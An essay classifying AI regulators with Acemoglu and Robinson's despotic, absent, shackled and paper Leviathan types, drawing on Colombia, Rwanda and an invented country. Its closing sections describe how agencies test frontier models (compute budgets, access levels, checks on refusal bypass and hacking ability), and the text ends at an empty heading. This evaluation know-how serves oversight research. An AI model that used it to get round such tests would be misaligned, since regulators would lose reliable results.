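# Despotic, paper and shackled Leviathans: classifying AI regulators

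## Four kinds of state in Acemoglu and Robinson

Daron Acemoglu, an economist, and James Robinson, a political scientist, classify states by what the state can do and how far the people living under it can control what it does. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), they call the four types the Despotic, Absent, Shackled and Paper Leviathans. Their earlier essay, *Paths to Inclusive Political Institutions* (2016), contains a long case study of the paper type. Both works deal with whole countries, so applying the scheme to single agencies, such as the public bodies that oversee artificial intelligence, extends it.

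The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote *Leviathan* during the English Civil War. He argued that people with no common power over them live in a war of all against all, and that the remedy is a state strong enough to keep everyone in awe. He named this state after the sea monster in the Book of Job.

### Despotic, absent and shackled states

Acemoglu and Robinson agree with Hobbes that people need a state to keep violence down, but not that any sufficiently strong state will do. They define a state's capacity as its ability to achieve its objectives, such as enforcing laws, settling disputes, taxing and regulating the economy, building roads and fighting wars. Capacity depends above all on officials, who must be present and have the means and motivation to carry out the plan. The objectives need not be good. One of the book's examples of effective administration is the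 system that Adolf Eichmann set up in annexed Austria in 1938. It brought together every office that a Jew had to visit before emigrating, from the tax authority to the police, and 45,000 people left the country in eight months, stripped of their property.

A Despotic Leviathan has that kind of capacity, and nobody outside it can check how the state uses it. Nazi Germany and Communist China are the leading cases. Acemoglu and Robinson call a state despotic when ordinary people have no means of influencing what it does with its power, even if it isn't cruel. A state could govern mildly for years and still be despotic if nobody could stop it from changing course.

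A society with an absent Leviathan has no effective central authority. The Tiv of south-eastern Nigeria had no chiefs before the British imposed some, and they used accusations of witchcraft against any man who was becoming too powerful. Customs can keep the peace in such societies, but Acemoglu and Robinson argue that they also form a "cage of norms", which can restrict people, especially women, as much as a despot would.

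The more surprising example is Lebanon, which has a seat in the United Nations and embassies around the world. Lebanon last held a census in 1932. Its religious communities divide government offices according to that census, and none of them trusts the others to conduct a new one. Parliament met 21 times between the June 2009 election and 2014. When the country's main landfill closed in July 2015, the government had no alternative, and rubbish piled up in Beirut. The communities provide health care and electricity, and some have their own armed men. They prefer this arrangement because each fears that a rival would capture a stronger state.

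A Shackled Leviathan has capacity too, but citizens can see what it does, contest it and remove the people in charge. The United States and the United Kingdom are the standard examples. Acemoglu and Robinson put less faith than most writers in formal institutions. They think a constitution is worth little unless people outside the government are organised and willing to challenge the government. Democracy and liberty "don't originate from checks and balances or from clever institutional design", as Acemoglu put it in MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*. The book illustrates the point with the Sumerian epic of Gilgamesh, in which the gods create a double to restrain a tyrannical king, but the restraint fails because the two become friends after a single fight.

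### The corridor and the Red Queen

The book's central diagram plots the power of society on the horizontal axis and the power of the state on the vertical one. *The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, Acemoglu and Robinson's slides for a talk at the World Bank, defines both. Society means everyone outside the elites, and its power consists of norms against hierarchy and mobilisation from below, which matter most when institutions make them permanent. The power of the state is the ability of elites and their institutions to dominate society plus the capacity of those institutions to get things done.

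China sits at the upper left of the diagram, with a strong state and a weak society, and the Tiv sit at the lower right. The shackled states are in the corridor, a narrow band that runs upwards and to the right between them. Arrows show which way a country tends to drift. If the state starts out stronger than society, it uses its lead to weaken society further. If society starts out stronger, people keep curbing would-be rulers and the state weakens. State and society both grow stronger only inside the corridor.

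The corridor does not reach the bottom left corner, where state and society are both weak. Acemoglu and Robinson explain the Tiv by arguing that people who cannot control a ruler once he has power do better to prevent one from arising. They concede that their two axes leave out a good deal, including conflicts within society and within the elite.

Acemoglu and Robinson call the process that keeps a country in the corridor the Red Queen effect, after the scene in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* where Alice and the Red Queen run as hard as they can and end up under the same tree. As the state takes on new powers, society has to become better organised to keep control of it. A society that trusts its own control will in turn let the state do more. Athens is their model case. In 594 BC Solon, the city's chief magistrate, abolished debt bondage, let anyone bring a lawsuit, and created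 officials to enforce the law, a job that had belonged to chiefs and families. After 508 BC Cleisthenes built up a tax system and public services, and formalised ostracism, which let citizens vote to banish a man for ten years. They banished only fifteen people in about 180 years, but every ambitious politician knew that they could. The process can also fail if the state or society becomes much stronger than the other, or if the two stop competing and try to destroy each other, as happened in Weimar Germany.

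The diagram's most contestable claim is that a state under challenge eventually acquires more capacity than a state that nobody can challenge, shown by the arrow inside the corridor ending higher than the despotic one. Acemoglu and Robinson support this with evidence from China. The government had banned illegal school fees five times since 2005, but parents went on paying them. In 2007 Li Keqiang, later the premier, described the country's GDP figures as "man-made and unreliable". Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a state needs truthful information from its citizens and officials, and that people who fear the state withhold it. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of episodes from one country, and a sceptic could list things that the Chinese state does quickly and on a vast scale. Acemoglu and Robinson later turned the race between state and society into a formal model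 in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (2023).

### Colombia as a Paper Leviathan

The fourth type, the Paper Leviathan, is not marked on the diagram. In Acemoglu and Robinson's sense, it is a state that has the outward form of authority (ministries, statutes, an army) but is neither capable nor accountable. Surdea-Hernea (2022), in *Book review*, objects that Acemoglu and Robinson had to bring in this category to patch their theory. The objection is only half right, because the type was already in their 2016 essay and so was not improvised for the book. But it does fit the diagram poorly. The vertical axis combines domination and capacity, whereas paper states, according to the book's summary, may act as despots while lacking a despot's capacity. Another reviewer, in *Commissioned Book Review*, describes the type as a mixture of some of the worst features of the others.

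Colombia in the early 2010s is the essay's main example. Taxes came to about 14 per cent of national income, and personal income tax to only 1 per cent. Public employees made up 4.7 per cent of the labour force, compared with an average of 15 per cent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In some ministries half the staff were "provisional", meaning that managers had hired them outside the normal rules, and Acemoglu and Robinson suspect patronage in most of these cases. The national census was largely a sample.

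Armed groups ran large parts of Colombia. One paramilitary unit of 250 men, the José Luis Zuluaga Front, operated openly on the main road between Bogotá and Medellín. It taxed every landowner and business in its territory, built hundreds of kilometres of roads, paid teachers and opened a health clinic. It also had a written legal code, a radio station and a hymn.

Acemoglu and Robinson find the most revealing evidence in Colombia's Victims Law, the flagship policy that President Juan Manuel Santos signed in June 2011. Some 4.8 million Colombians had fled their homes during the long internal conflict, leaving behind about 6 million hectares, an area the size of Massachusetts and Maryland combined. The law set up a procedure to return millions of hectares over ten years. A Restitution Unit would examine each claim and then seek a court ruling in the claimant's favour.

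Two years later Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, checked on progress. By June 2013 the Unit had received more than 43,500 claims and had started to examine fewer than a fifth of them. It had obtained roughly 450 rulings ordering restitution, about one for every hundred claims, and one family had returned to live on its land as a result of those rulings.

Part of the reason was fear. Hundreds of people who tried to use the procedure received threats, and prosecutors had acted on only 1 per cent of 17,000 accusations against those who had driven people out. The law let the state pay for bodyguards, which Acemoglu and Robinson read as an admission that the state could not keep claimants safe by ordinary means. In November 2014 Amnesty International found that just over 300 people had won land back, and most of them could not occupy it because someone else was living there. A quarter of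 the restored land had gone to one person. The Fundación Forjando Futuro, a Colombian foundation, worked out that at the current pace the Unit would need 529 years to deal with the existing claims.

That last number, the one people remember, is a projection based on a new office's pace in its first few years, and new offices often speed up. It is better evidence of how little had happened by 2014 than of how long the work would take. The fall from 43,500 claims to one family at home is harder to explain away, because the government had chosen this policy as its priority.

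Although the Colombian state could not return a farm to its owner, it was still dangerous to its citizens. Under Álvaro Uribe, who became president in 2002, the army offered soldiers money and holidays for killing guerrillas. Soldiers responded by murdering civilians and dressing the bodies as guerrillas. A conservative estimate is 1,500 victims, but there may have been as many as 3,000. For years, no court or legislature stopped the killings.

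### Reluctance from the bottom and from the top

Acemoglu and Robinson give two reasons why a state like this does not get stronger. Colombians have been reluctant "from the bottom" to hand power to a central state, because they feared they could not control it. The people who run the state have been reluctant "from the top" to build it up, because its weakness suits them.

The fear from below has a long history in Colombia. The country became an extremely loose federation under the constitution of 1863 and dismantled its national army. A law of 1867 required the national government to observe "the strictest neutrality" if rebels tried to overthrow the government of any member state. Colombia repealed that law in 1880, but as late as 1980 the penal code punished armed rebellion with only three to six years in prison. When the national legislature debated a new land reform agency in the 1960s,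 one congressman warned his colleagues that they were about to create "a leviathan". A colonial saying, *obedezco pero no cumplo* ("I obey but I do not comply"), expresses the same attitude.

"From the bottom" is slightly misleading for some of this evidence, because many of the people who resisted the centre were regional elites with land and followers, who were protecting their own position as well as anyone's liberty. Acemoglu and Robinson have a better case when they describe a general habit of disregarding official rules at every level of society, which they compare with the Tiv's hostility to chiefs.

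Those at the top are reluctant to strengthen the state because they gain from its weakness in several ways. Where paramilitaries control a district, a politician can buy its votes from them in bulk, which is cheaper than competing for voters one by one. Where the state provides little, people organise locally and ask for small local favours, which a government can easily meet or deflect. If the state provided services to everyone, people would learn to make national demands. Weak law also lets the well connected take land in remote areas. In 2012 it emerged that a leading law firm, which also advised the government, had helped to create shell companies through which multinationals and rich Colombians got round the limits in the land reform laws.

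In *The Weak State Trap*, Fergusson, Molina and Robinson looked for this pattern in data from Colombia. They measured clientelism, the exchange of favours for political support, by how often people sold their votes, and state weakness by how often people evaded tax. The two were closely correlated across individuals and small areas, and many people regarded both as acceptable. This correlation cannot show which causes the other. They think each reinforces the other, and if they are right, a new law or a bigger budget would not be enough to get a country out of the trap.

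### Rwanda and Argentina

The essay contrasts Colombia with Rwanda, which Acemoglu and Robinson call a "Real Leviathan". The term corresponds to the Despotic Leviathan of the later book, and China is an example of both. Rwanda's state capacity dates back to the seventeenth century, when a ruler named Ndori founded a kingdom there by lending cattle to clients in return for their loyalty and by creating a standing army. The administrative system has survived changes of regime since then. State officials at every level helped to organise the genocide of 1994, and although the country was left in ruins that year, it had a working administration again within two years. One researcher found local officials who kept a file on every resident.

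Neither of the constraints on the Colombian state exists in Rwanda. Society cannot hold the state back, because the government has silenced, destroyed or co-opted the press, the associations and the opposition parties. The rulers also do not gain from a weak state. President Paul Kagame won 95 per cent of the vote in 2003 and 93 per cent in 2010, so he does not need warlords to deliver votes. The Rwandan state can therefore provide public services and some economic growth, but it can also use the same organisation to commit mass murder.

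Colombians and Rwandans both lacked control over their state, but Colombians could at least evade it, ignore it or deny it legitimacy. This power to obstruct did not help them get their land back or hold the army accountable for its killings. For that, they would have needed a state that worked and responded to them.

Chapter 11 of the book adds Argentina, a richer country with a much larger bureaucracy. The blog post *I read The Narrow Corridor by Daron Acemoglu & James A. Robinson* (2024) summarises the argument that elites who do not have to recruit on merit can fill public posts with allies and supporters. Argentines call the ghost workers among them "gnocchi". The chapter describes the people who have to deal with this bureaucracy as "patients of the state". For his study *Patients of the State*, the sociologist Javier Auyero spent six months watching poor people wait in the main welfare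 office of the city of Buenos Aires. They rarely knew how long they would wait or what would come of it, and Auyero argues that this uncertainty taught them to be compliant clients instead of citizens with a claim. Such an office controls people quite effectively even though it delivers benefits poorly.

The Argentine case shows that the number of people a state employs is a poor measure of its capacity. Acemoglu and Robinson leave the distinction between paper and absent states rather unclear, but the two are weak for different reasons. Lebanon, an absent state, has the outward form of a state and, like Colombia, a paper state, lacks a proper census. In Lebanon, strong communities keep the state weak on purpose. The book mainly attributes the weakness of paper states to rulers who fear that building up the state would mobilise society and reduce their own control.

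### The strict and the loose sense of "paper"

A Paper Leviathan is therefore unaccountable by definition. Acemoglu and Robinson write that both Paper and Real Leviathans operate without input from society, and their whole explanation of why paper states stay weak depends on this.

When people call a regulator a paper body, they usually mean only that it has a formal mandate and lacks the means to use it. They leave open whether anyone can hold it to account. For example, an agency might have nine employees to enforce a law that covers thousands of companies. Its head appears before a parliamentary committee every few months, it publishes its decisions, and companies and citizens can challenge them in court. This agency is a Paper Leviathan in the loose sense but not in the strict one, because it is weak but accountable.

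The remedy depends on the cause of the weakness. If an agency is merely short of staff, a legislature that can see the problem can vote it more money. If the people in charge benefit from the weakness, the money may well go to the gnocchi. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, since a legislature may also underfund an agency deliberately, in which case the reluctance lies with the legislature rather than the agency's leaders. Taken by itself, the Victims Law seems to fit the loose sense, with an ambitious mandate, very little delivery, and independent groups who were free to count the failures and publish them. Colombia is a Paper Leviathan in the strict sense because of the patronage and the murdered civilians.

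### AI regulators, safety institutes and model tests

An AI regulator is a public body with legal authority to make or enforce rules for those who develop, sell or use AI. Depending on the law, it may be able to demand documents, order changes to a product, take it off the market or impose a fine. Many of these bodies are older than the technology. A data protection authority, for instance, can act against an AI company that misuses personal data, even if the law it enforces doesn't mention AI.

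An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. It usually cannot compel companies to do anything, so it gets access to their models by agreement. It mostly produces test results, new testing methods and advice for the rest of government.

The models are mainly frontier models, general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones available. In a pre-release test, the developer lets testers work with such a model before the public can use it. Sometimes they get the version that customers will get, and sometimes one without the usual safeguards, which better shows what someone could do by misusing the model. They might check whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon, whether it can break into a computer network by itself, and how easily a user can get around its refusals. Then they report what they found. Unless a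 law gives a public body the power to hold back the release, the developer decides whether to fix any problems first.

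## Three questions for sorting regulators

The first step in sorting AI regulators into the four types is to decide whether to classify a single public body, one of its functions, or a country's whole system of AI oversight. The three questions are then whether it has a mandate, whether it has the capacity to use that mandate, and whether anyone outside can constrain it. The names of the types and the concern with capacity and accountability come from Acemoglu and Robinson. The choice of unit extends their scheme because agencies vary more in form than countries do, and the separate question about mandate does so because agencies do not write their own laws.

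### Choosing the unit

A rating of a whole country averages over agencies that may have little in common. In *What Is Governance?*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2013) calls China's 75th place in a 2011 corruption index virtually meaningless, since a railway ministry and a central bank are very different. He thought the Indian agency that auctioned radio spectrum needed stricter rules after a scandal, while Hyderabad's water authority needed relief from conflicting political orders. Fukuyama concludes that anyone measuring the quality of a state has to break it down by function, region and level of government. He cites a study that covered more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies and could identify "islands of excellence" that a national figure would miss.

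In AI oversight, the best unit to classify depends on the question being asked. A legislature deciding on an agency's budget should look at that agency. The function is a better unit when several bodies share a job, such as checking frontier models before release, or when one body does some jobs better than others. Someone who wants to know whether a company could escape oversight altogether should look mainly at the whole system.

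### Mandate, capacity and constraint

A mandate is what the law allows a body to demand, forbid or punish. If a government tells an institute to study dangerous models but gives it no power over the companies that build them, the institute has no mandate in this sense.

The corridor diagram does not show legal form, so paper and absent states are easy to confuse unless one asks about it separately. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), Songhori had language models score twelve countries, decade by decade, on the power of the state and the power of society, each from 0 to 10. In one model's scoring, Lebanon ended at about 1.9 for the state and 4.8 for society, and Somalia at 2.6 and 4.6. Despite these similar scores, Songhori classes Lebanon as paper and Somalia as absent, because Lebanon has a constitution and formal institutions that it cannot enforce. Acemoglu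 and Robinson count Lebanon as absent.

Capacity means the staff, money, compute, access to models and enforcement practice a regulator has to carry out its mandate. How much it needs depends on the job. Ten people may be enough to keep a public register of chatbots but far too few to inspect every frontier model.

A regulator is constrained when courts, legislatures, the press and the public can see what it does, contest it and get it reversed. Orders from a minister don't count as constraint, because a regulator that answers only to its minister is subordinate, and the minister may be using it as an instrument.

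It is better to answer each question yes or no, with reasons, and to name both possible types where the evidence is divided. Yes-or-no answers are crude, since all three questions are matters of degree, but a finer scale would look more exact without necessarily being more reliable. When Songhori compared the models' scores with an established expert index, the decade-to-decade changes in state power on the two measures were almost uncorrelated for most countries. This is partly because the index measured only control over territory, which hardly varies in a settled state. Still, if two careful attempts to score the power of whole countries can differ this much, a score of 6.5 for a three-year-old agency would mean very little.

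| Mandate | Capacity | Constraint | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Shackled Leviathan |
| Yes | Yes | No | Despotic Leviathan |
| Yes | No | Yes | Paper Leviathan, loose sense only |
| Yes | No | No | Paper Leviathan, strict sense |
| No | No | Either | Absent Leviathan |
| No, and it compels nobody | Yes | Either | No name in the original scheme |
| None or unclear, but it compels companies in fact | Yes | No | Despotic Leviathan |

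The absent type fits an area of AI better than a single body. An advisory council with no powers or staff has neither mandate nor capacity, but another agency may be overseeing the same companies well. One can call an area absent only after checking every public body that might cover it.

Acemoglu and Robinson didn't need a type with capacity but no mandate, because a state that can make people do things can usually also pass a law that entitles it to. An agency can't pass its own laws. It may employ excellent engineers and test models that companies lend it, yet have no legal power to act on the results until a legislature grants it. Such an agency differs from a Paper Leviathan, which has the legal power but lacks the capacity to use it.

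The last row of the table covers a body that compels companies without clear legal authority. Suppose a ministry asks developers to postpone a new model. No statute backs the request, but the developers agree because they depend on the ministry for government contracts. If a company that refused would lose its contracts, the ministry has power in fact, even without a statute. The ministry also fails on constraint, because nobody is enforcing the limits of its legal powers, which are among the first things courts and legislatures should enforce. It is therefore despotic in this function, even if the postponement was a good idea. If a court later strikes down the demand and the ministry complies, the ministry passes on constraint but no longer has power in fact.

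### An invented regulator

The parliament of Norvia, an imaginary country, has set up an AI Commission that fines employers whose hiring software discriminates. The Commission may also demand access to any frontier model before release, and forbid the release if it finds the model dangerous.

Forty-six of the Commission's 50 employees work on hiring software. They close about 900 cases a year, and a tribunal hears appeals and sometimes reduces the fines. The other four deal with frontier models. They have no computers that could run such a model and have never completed an inspection. A parliamentary committee questions the head of the Commission twice a year and publishes the answers.

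It is better to classify the Commission separately for each of its two functions, because an average would describe neither. The Commission is a Shackled Leviathan for hiring software and a Paper Leviathan, in the loose sense, for frontier models. A single label for the whole body would depend on which function counts for more. It would be shackled if judged by where the staff work, but paper if judged by which failure could do the most damage.

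Norvia's interior ministry also runs a Signals Office, with 200 engineers and a large computing cluster. A secret decree lets the Office order any developer to hand over a model or withdraw it from sale, and no court may hear a complaint. The Office has used this power three times. Control of frontier models in Norvia as a whole is therefore despotic, although it looked like a paper function when we considered only the Commission. No Norvian body has the authority or the staff to examine AI companions for children, so regulation in that area is absent.

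All three questions have to be asked about the same unit. Someone who took the mandate from the Commission's statute, the capacity from the Signals Office and the constraint from the tribunal would wrongly identify a Shackled Leviathan. The Office's engineers would count towards the Commission's capacity only if the Commission could call on them, for instance by ordering a test and receiving the results.

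### Where the axes come from

The corridor diagram puts domination and capacity on one axis, but the three questions separate them. The sociologist Michael Mann also separates them in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), which distinguishes two things people mean when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions a state's elite can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in civil society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory.

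A Chinese emperor had almost unlimited despotic power. He could do as he wished with anyone within reach, but his infrastructural power was weak and most people were out of reach. A modern democracy has weak despotic power and strong infrastructural power. Its leaders cannot have an opponent killed, but its tax office can take a share of nearly everyone's wages at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

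Combining the two gives Mann four kinds of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal | Bureaucratic |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial | Authoritarian |

The shackled type corresponds roughly to Mann's bureaucratic state, and the despotic type to his authoritarian state. The strict paper type is closest to the imperial state, which could treat people as it liked but needed other powerful groups to help it govern. The loose paper type and the absent type would both have to be classed as feudal, because Mann classifies states by what they can do, not by what the law entitles them to do.

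Mann also thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably traded some infrastructural reach for despotic power, since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. This anticipates Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that a contested state ends up with more capacity, although Mann's evidence comes from a single war.

Despotic and infrastructural power are separate in principle but affect each other in practice. Mann expected that a state with more reach would make more binding rules, and so be more likely to gain despotic power over individuals and marginal groups. *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, a later article on the same concepts, adds that infrastructural power can serve despotic ends, especially in wartime, but also gives firms and civil society groups channels for contesting what the state does. An earlier judgement of how constrained a regulator is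 may therefore no longer hold once it acquires new means.

Fukuyama is the source for applying such axes to single agencies. He thought political scientists had paid too much attention to the institutions that check power and too little to the ones that use it. He defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic, and proposes to place each agency on a chart of capacity against autonomy. Capacity consists of resources and the professionalism of the staff. Autonomy depends on how many orders an agency's political masters give it and how detailed they are: the fewer and more general the orders, the more autonomy it has. (Fukuyama calls these orders "mandates", a different use of the word from the one in the table.)

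He argues that the quality of government first rises and then falls as autonomy increases. At one end, politicians micromanage an agency until it can't use its judgement. Amtrak, the American passenger railway, could become profitable if Congress did not require it to serve thinly populated areas. At the other end, an agency escapes political control and sets its own goals, as the armed forces of Imperial Germany and Japan did before the world wars. The best level of autonomy depends on the agency's capacity. An agency full of incompetent political appointees needs tight rules, whereas one full of well-trained professionals does better with more freedom.

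An agency can be both autonomous and constrained. It could have wide freedom in its daily work and still have to publish its decisions and defend them in court. Another could have little of either, following a minister's instructions to the letter in complete secrecy. Fukuyama's axis therefore cannot replace the question about constraint, but it does guard against reading constraint as outside direction of an agency's work. A yes on constraint requires that outsiders can find out about a decision and get it reversed. A legislature that tried to direct the work could ruin a capable agency.

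### Earlier uses of the corridor in writing on AI

The published work closest to this procedure is about a different subject. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines how artificial general intelligence, AI that can match or exceed people at every decision-making task, would affect the balance between state and society. It describes two ways out of the corridor. A state could use such systems to watch and control its citizens and become a Despotic Leviathan. Or the systems could spread among individuals and private groups faster than through government, until the state lost its authority and became an Absent Leviathan.

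They examine these dangers in government at three levels. The micro level is the single decision or task inside an agency. For example, the American tax authority audits many people who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for its rule-based software. A more capable system might examine the complicated returns of the rich instead. The meso level is the structure of the organisation. Here they expect more agencies in which software makes the decisions and few officials deal with the public, and they worry that a handful of people would control these agencies. The macro level is the setting of goals through voting and other democratic input, which might one day include "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that express their preferences for them.

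At all three levels, the state is mainly a user of AI. Agencies that oversee AI appear only in passing, as when the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall software that let cars roll through stop signs. Bullock and colleagues use the case to show that automation makes every minor offence visible, but they don't ask what means the regulator had or who could have overruled it. They also leave out the paper Leviathan, although their bibliography includes the 2016 essay with the Colombian case study.

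Nobody appears to have applied the Paper Leviathan to AI regulators in print. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) comes closest, though it doesn't use the term. It describes a scenario in which AI advances quickly and American government barely changes. By the early 2030s, regulatory agencies "lack the capacity to track it all" and can enforce the rules in only a small part of their jurisdictions. These agencies fit the loose paper type, although they mostly oversee labour, trade and medicines. Later in the scenario, powerful computers become so common that the government's safety regime for AI breaks down, and private infrastructure companies decide who may deploy a new system. The scenario isn't evidence about existing regulators, but it describes a way of becoming a paper body that Colombia does not illustrate, in which the agency keeps its staff and budget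 while the thing it regulates outgrows them.

### Whether the types fit agencies

An obvious objection is that an agency is part of a state and has no society of its own. The corridor describes the balance of power between a whole society and its state. An agency has only the powers a legislature has given it, and the legislature can vote to take them back. An AI regulator also governs much less of people's lives than a state such as Colombia does.

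Acemoglu and Robinson's types describe states, but they can also be used to sort agencies, because an agency has outsiders who can push back, including the companies it regulates, people harmed by AI products, and journalists. Their explanation of how states change is much harder to apply to agencies. In their account, a state gains capacity as society challenges it, but an agency that loses a big court case may lose half its budget the following year. An agency's type therefore describes it at a particular date and doesn't predict how it will change. The answers to the three questions also depend on the surrounding state, since an agency shares its courts and press with the rest of the country. If judges never rule against the government, a right of appeal against the AI regulator is of little use.

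In *State-in-Society 2.0*, a review of *The Narrow Corridor* and two other books, Wang criticises all three for treating state and society as separate, competing entities. Wang argues that the people who run a state often belong to clans, regions or ethnic groups and work on their behalf. If they are connected to groups all over the country, as the aristocracy of Tang China was, they favour a strong central state and can jointly restrain its ruler. If each of them serves only a home region, as in medieval France, they prefer to leave services to their own groups, and the ruler can play them off against one another.

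AI oversight has similar overlaps. A regulator may recruit its engineers from the companies it inspects and lose them to the same companies a few years later, and an independent testing firm may depend on contracts from both sides. The three questions still apply because they depend on whether someone could get a decision reversed and would have a reason to try, which doesn't require a clean border between state and society. But Wang's point shows how easy it is to make the mistake of counting the watchdogs without looking at whom they depend on. At the extreme, the overlap amounts to regulatory capture, in which the agency serves the companies instead of the public.

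The hardest objection is that AI companies don't fit the model. In *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic, and Inclusive States*, Acemoglu and Robinson model a contest between a state controlled by a ruler or a group of elites and a civil society that represents "non-elite citizens". The developer of a frontier model is neither. It doesn't govern, but it may have far more compute and expertise than the agency meant to inspect it. Mann noticed the general problem in 1984, when he wrote that capitalist democracies are strong in relation to individuals and weaker groups but "feeble in relation to dominant groups", at least compared with most states in history. Fukuyama's critics similarly complained that he concentrated on governments and ignored governance by private actors, according to Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013).

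One response is to treat companies as a separate actor, alongside the people and the state. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) do this in *The Digital Gorilla*, and argue that some AI systems now deserve a place as a fourth actor. They designed their model for liberal democracies with market economies and leave authoritarian systems to a separate inquiry, so it would be awkward to use for comparing China with the United States. The alternative is to count companies as an unusually strong part of society. Wang notes that the political scientist Joel Migdal did this in *Strong Societies and Weak States* (1988), which lists huge foreign-owned companies, along with families and neighbourhood groups, among the organisations that compete with a state to set the rules people live by.

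Classifying a regulator requires distinguishing two kinds of company resistance. A regulator lacks capacity if a company can ignore its order and nothing happens. It is constrained if the company can challenge the order in court and both sides must obey the ruling. Capacity should be judged against the strongest company the mandate covers, because many agencies can make a small firm comply but would struggle with the largest developer.

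Companies also tend to check a regulator only when it does too much. They have good reason to sue over an order that is too strict, but no reason to complain about an inspection that never took place. Any check on a regulator that does too little therefore depends on whether the public, the press or a legislature can challenge it.

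## How to test a regulator's capacity

A regulator's legal powers are a poor guide to its ability to use them. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a worldwide comparison of laws against misinformation, scores the powers that each country gives its authorities, from ordering a correction to imprisoning people. These scores had almost no correlation with the effectiveness of the country's government (about −0.03, where 0 means no relationship). The comparison covers misinformation laws rather than AI regulation, and the effectiveness rating is for the whole government rather than the agency in charge.

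Comparisons of AI law also often examine only the documents. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed way to score the policies of seven countries and the European Union, but warns that it does not estimate how well anyone enforces them. Judging capacity also requires looking at a regulator's resources and what it has done.

### Staff, pay and budget

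The first step is to count the regulator's staff who could test a model themselves or spot a gap in a developer's technical report. Annual reports often give only the total headcount, so job advertisements and answers to legislators' questions can be more useful. A regulator's technical capacity is weak if it has only a handful of such staff for a large field, if technical posts stay vacant for a year, or if the most it can pay is a small fraction of what AI companies offer.

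According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), few fields have fiercer competition for specialists than AI, and in Europe the Commission and the member states also compete with each other for them. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) cites an estimate that 60 per cent of new machine learning PhDs went into industry in 2020 and less than 2 per cent into government.

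Headcounts and job titles can make a regulator look stronger than it is. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) reports that in late 2024, 89 per cent of the chief AI officers whom US federal agencies had publicly named already had another main job. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that a regulator's knowledge of an industry quickly becomes stale as the industry changes. An engineer who left a developer three years ago, for example, may know little about its current systems. High turnover is a better sign of weak staff than low pay, which some engineers accept for interesting work.

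The relevant budget figure is what the regulator spent on the function in question last year. Announcements often give a total for several years, which may include research grants or programmes to promote AI. A weak regulator has no budget line for the work, or has money for only one year and so can't offer anyone a permanent job. Stanford HAI found that 65 per cent of federal agencies had not asked Congress for any specific AI funding for 2025, although an uncertain budget year may explain some of this. Excluding the Department of Defense, those that did ask wanted an average of $270,000 to run the chief AI officer's office, enough for one or two people. A large budget can also overstate capacity if the agency can't hire quickly enough to spend it.

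### Compute for testing

Testing a frontier model takes computing power as well as people. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, the short pieces of words that models read and write, a model may use on each task. This keeps tests affordable but can make a model look less capable than it is.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, measured how models become more capable with more compute in a July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*. About 8 per cent of the tasks in a set of hacking tests could be solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and some needed 50 million. In one longer exercise, models had to break into a simulated computer network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

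AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, the horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend in time horizons among models released over the previous year was also about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

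*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the briefing, covers up to 12 models and seven sets of tasks, with five attempts at each task. Extra compute did not help everywhere. On medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. The hacking results come from separate, earlier runs in which models received automatic feedback on whether they had succeeded, which made it easier to keep trying. This advantage is fairly realistic, since a real attacker can often see whether an attack has worked. McFadyen and colleagues also kept their methods simple, so a determined user might get more out of the same models.

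To judge a regulator's compute, one should check the token limits in its published tests and whether scores were still rising when testing stopped. A single score at one small token budget is weak evidence, especially for a claim that a model is safe. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the budgets beyond which more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. Owning a large computer is limited evidence of capacity because, as Prabhakar and colleagues point out, a national supercomputer may be unsuitable for AI work or closed to outside users. A regulator that tests on the developer's machines may need little hardware, but the developer can limit what the regulator runs.

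### Access to models

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its written reasoning. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Testers may also want access to materials such as training data, internal documents and a version of the model without the usual safeguards.

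A regulator's capacity depends partly on which of these it gets, how long before release it gets them, and whether it can also examine models that the company uses only internally. Internal use matters because a model can leak secrets or damage systems before any customer sees it. Brundage and colleagues found that outside testers rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch and often had only days. Most could not see the AI systems that companies used internally. Government institutes in Britain and the United States sometimes got deeper access than other testers, but developers still decided how much to show them.

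Outsiders can learn little from a signed access agreement unless its terms are public. The tested model may also differ from the one on sale, because developers update models during a test and sometimes switch to a cheaper version when demand is high, without telling the testers. A regulator with good access should be able to say which version it tested and what the developer has changed since.

### Information demands and penalties

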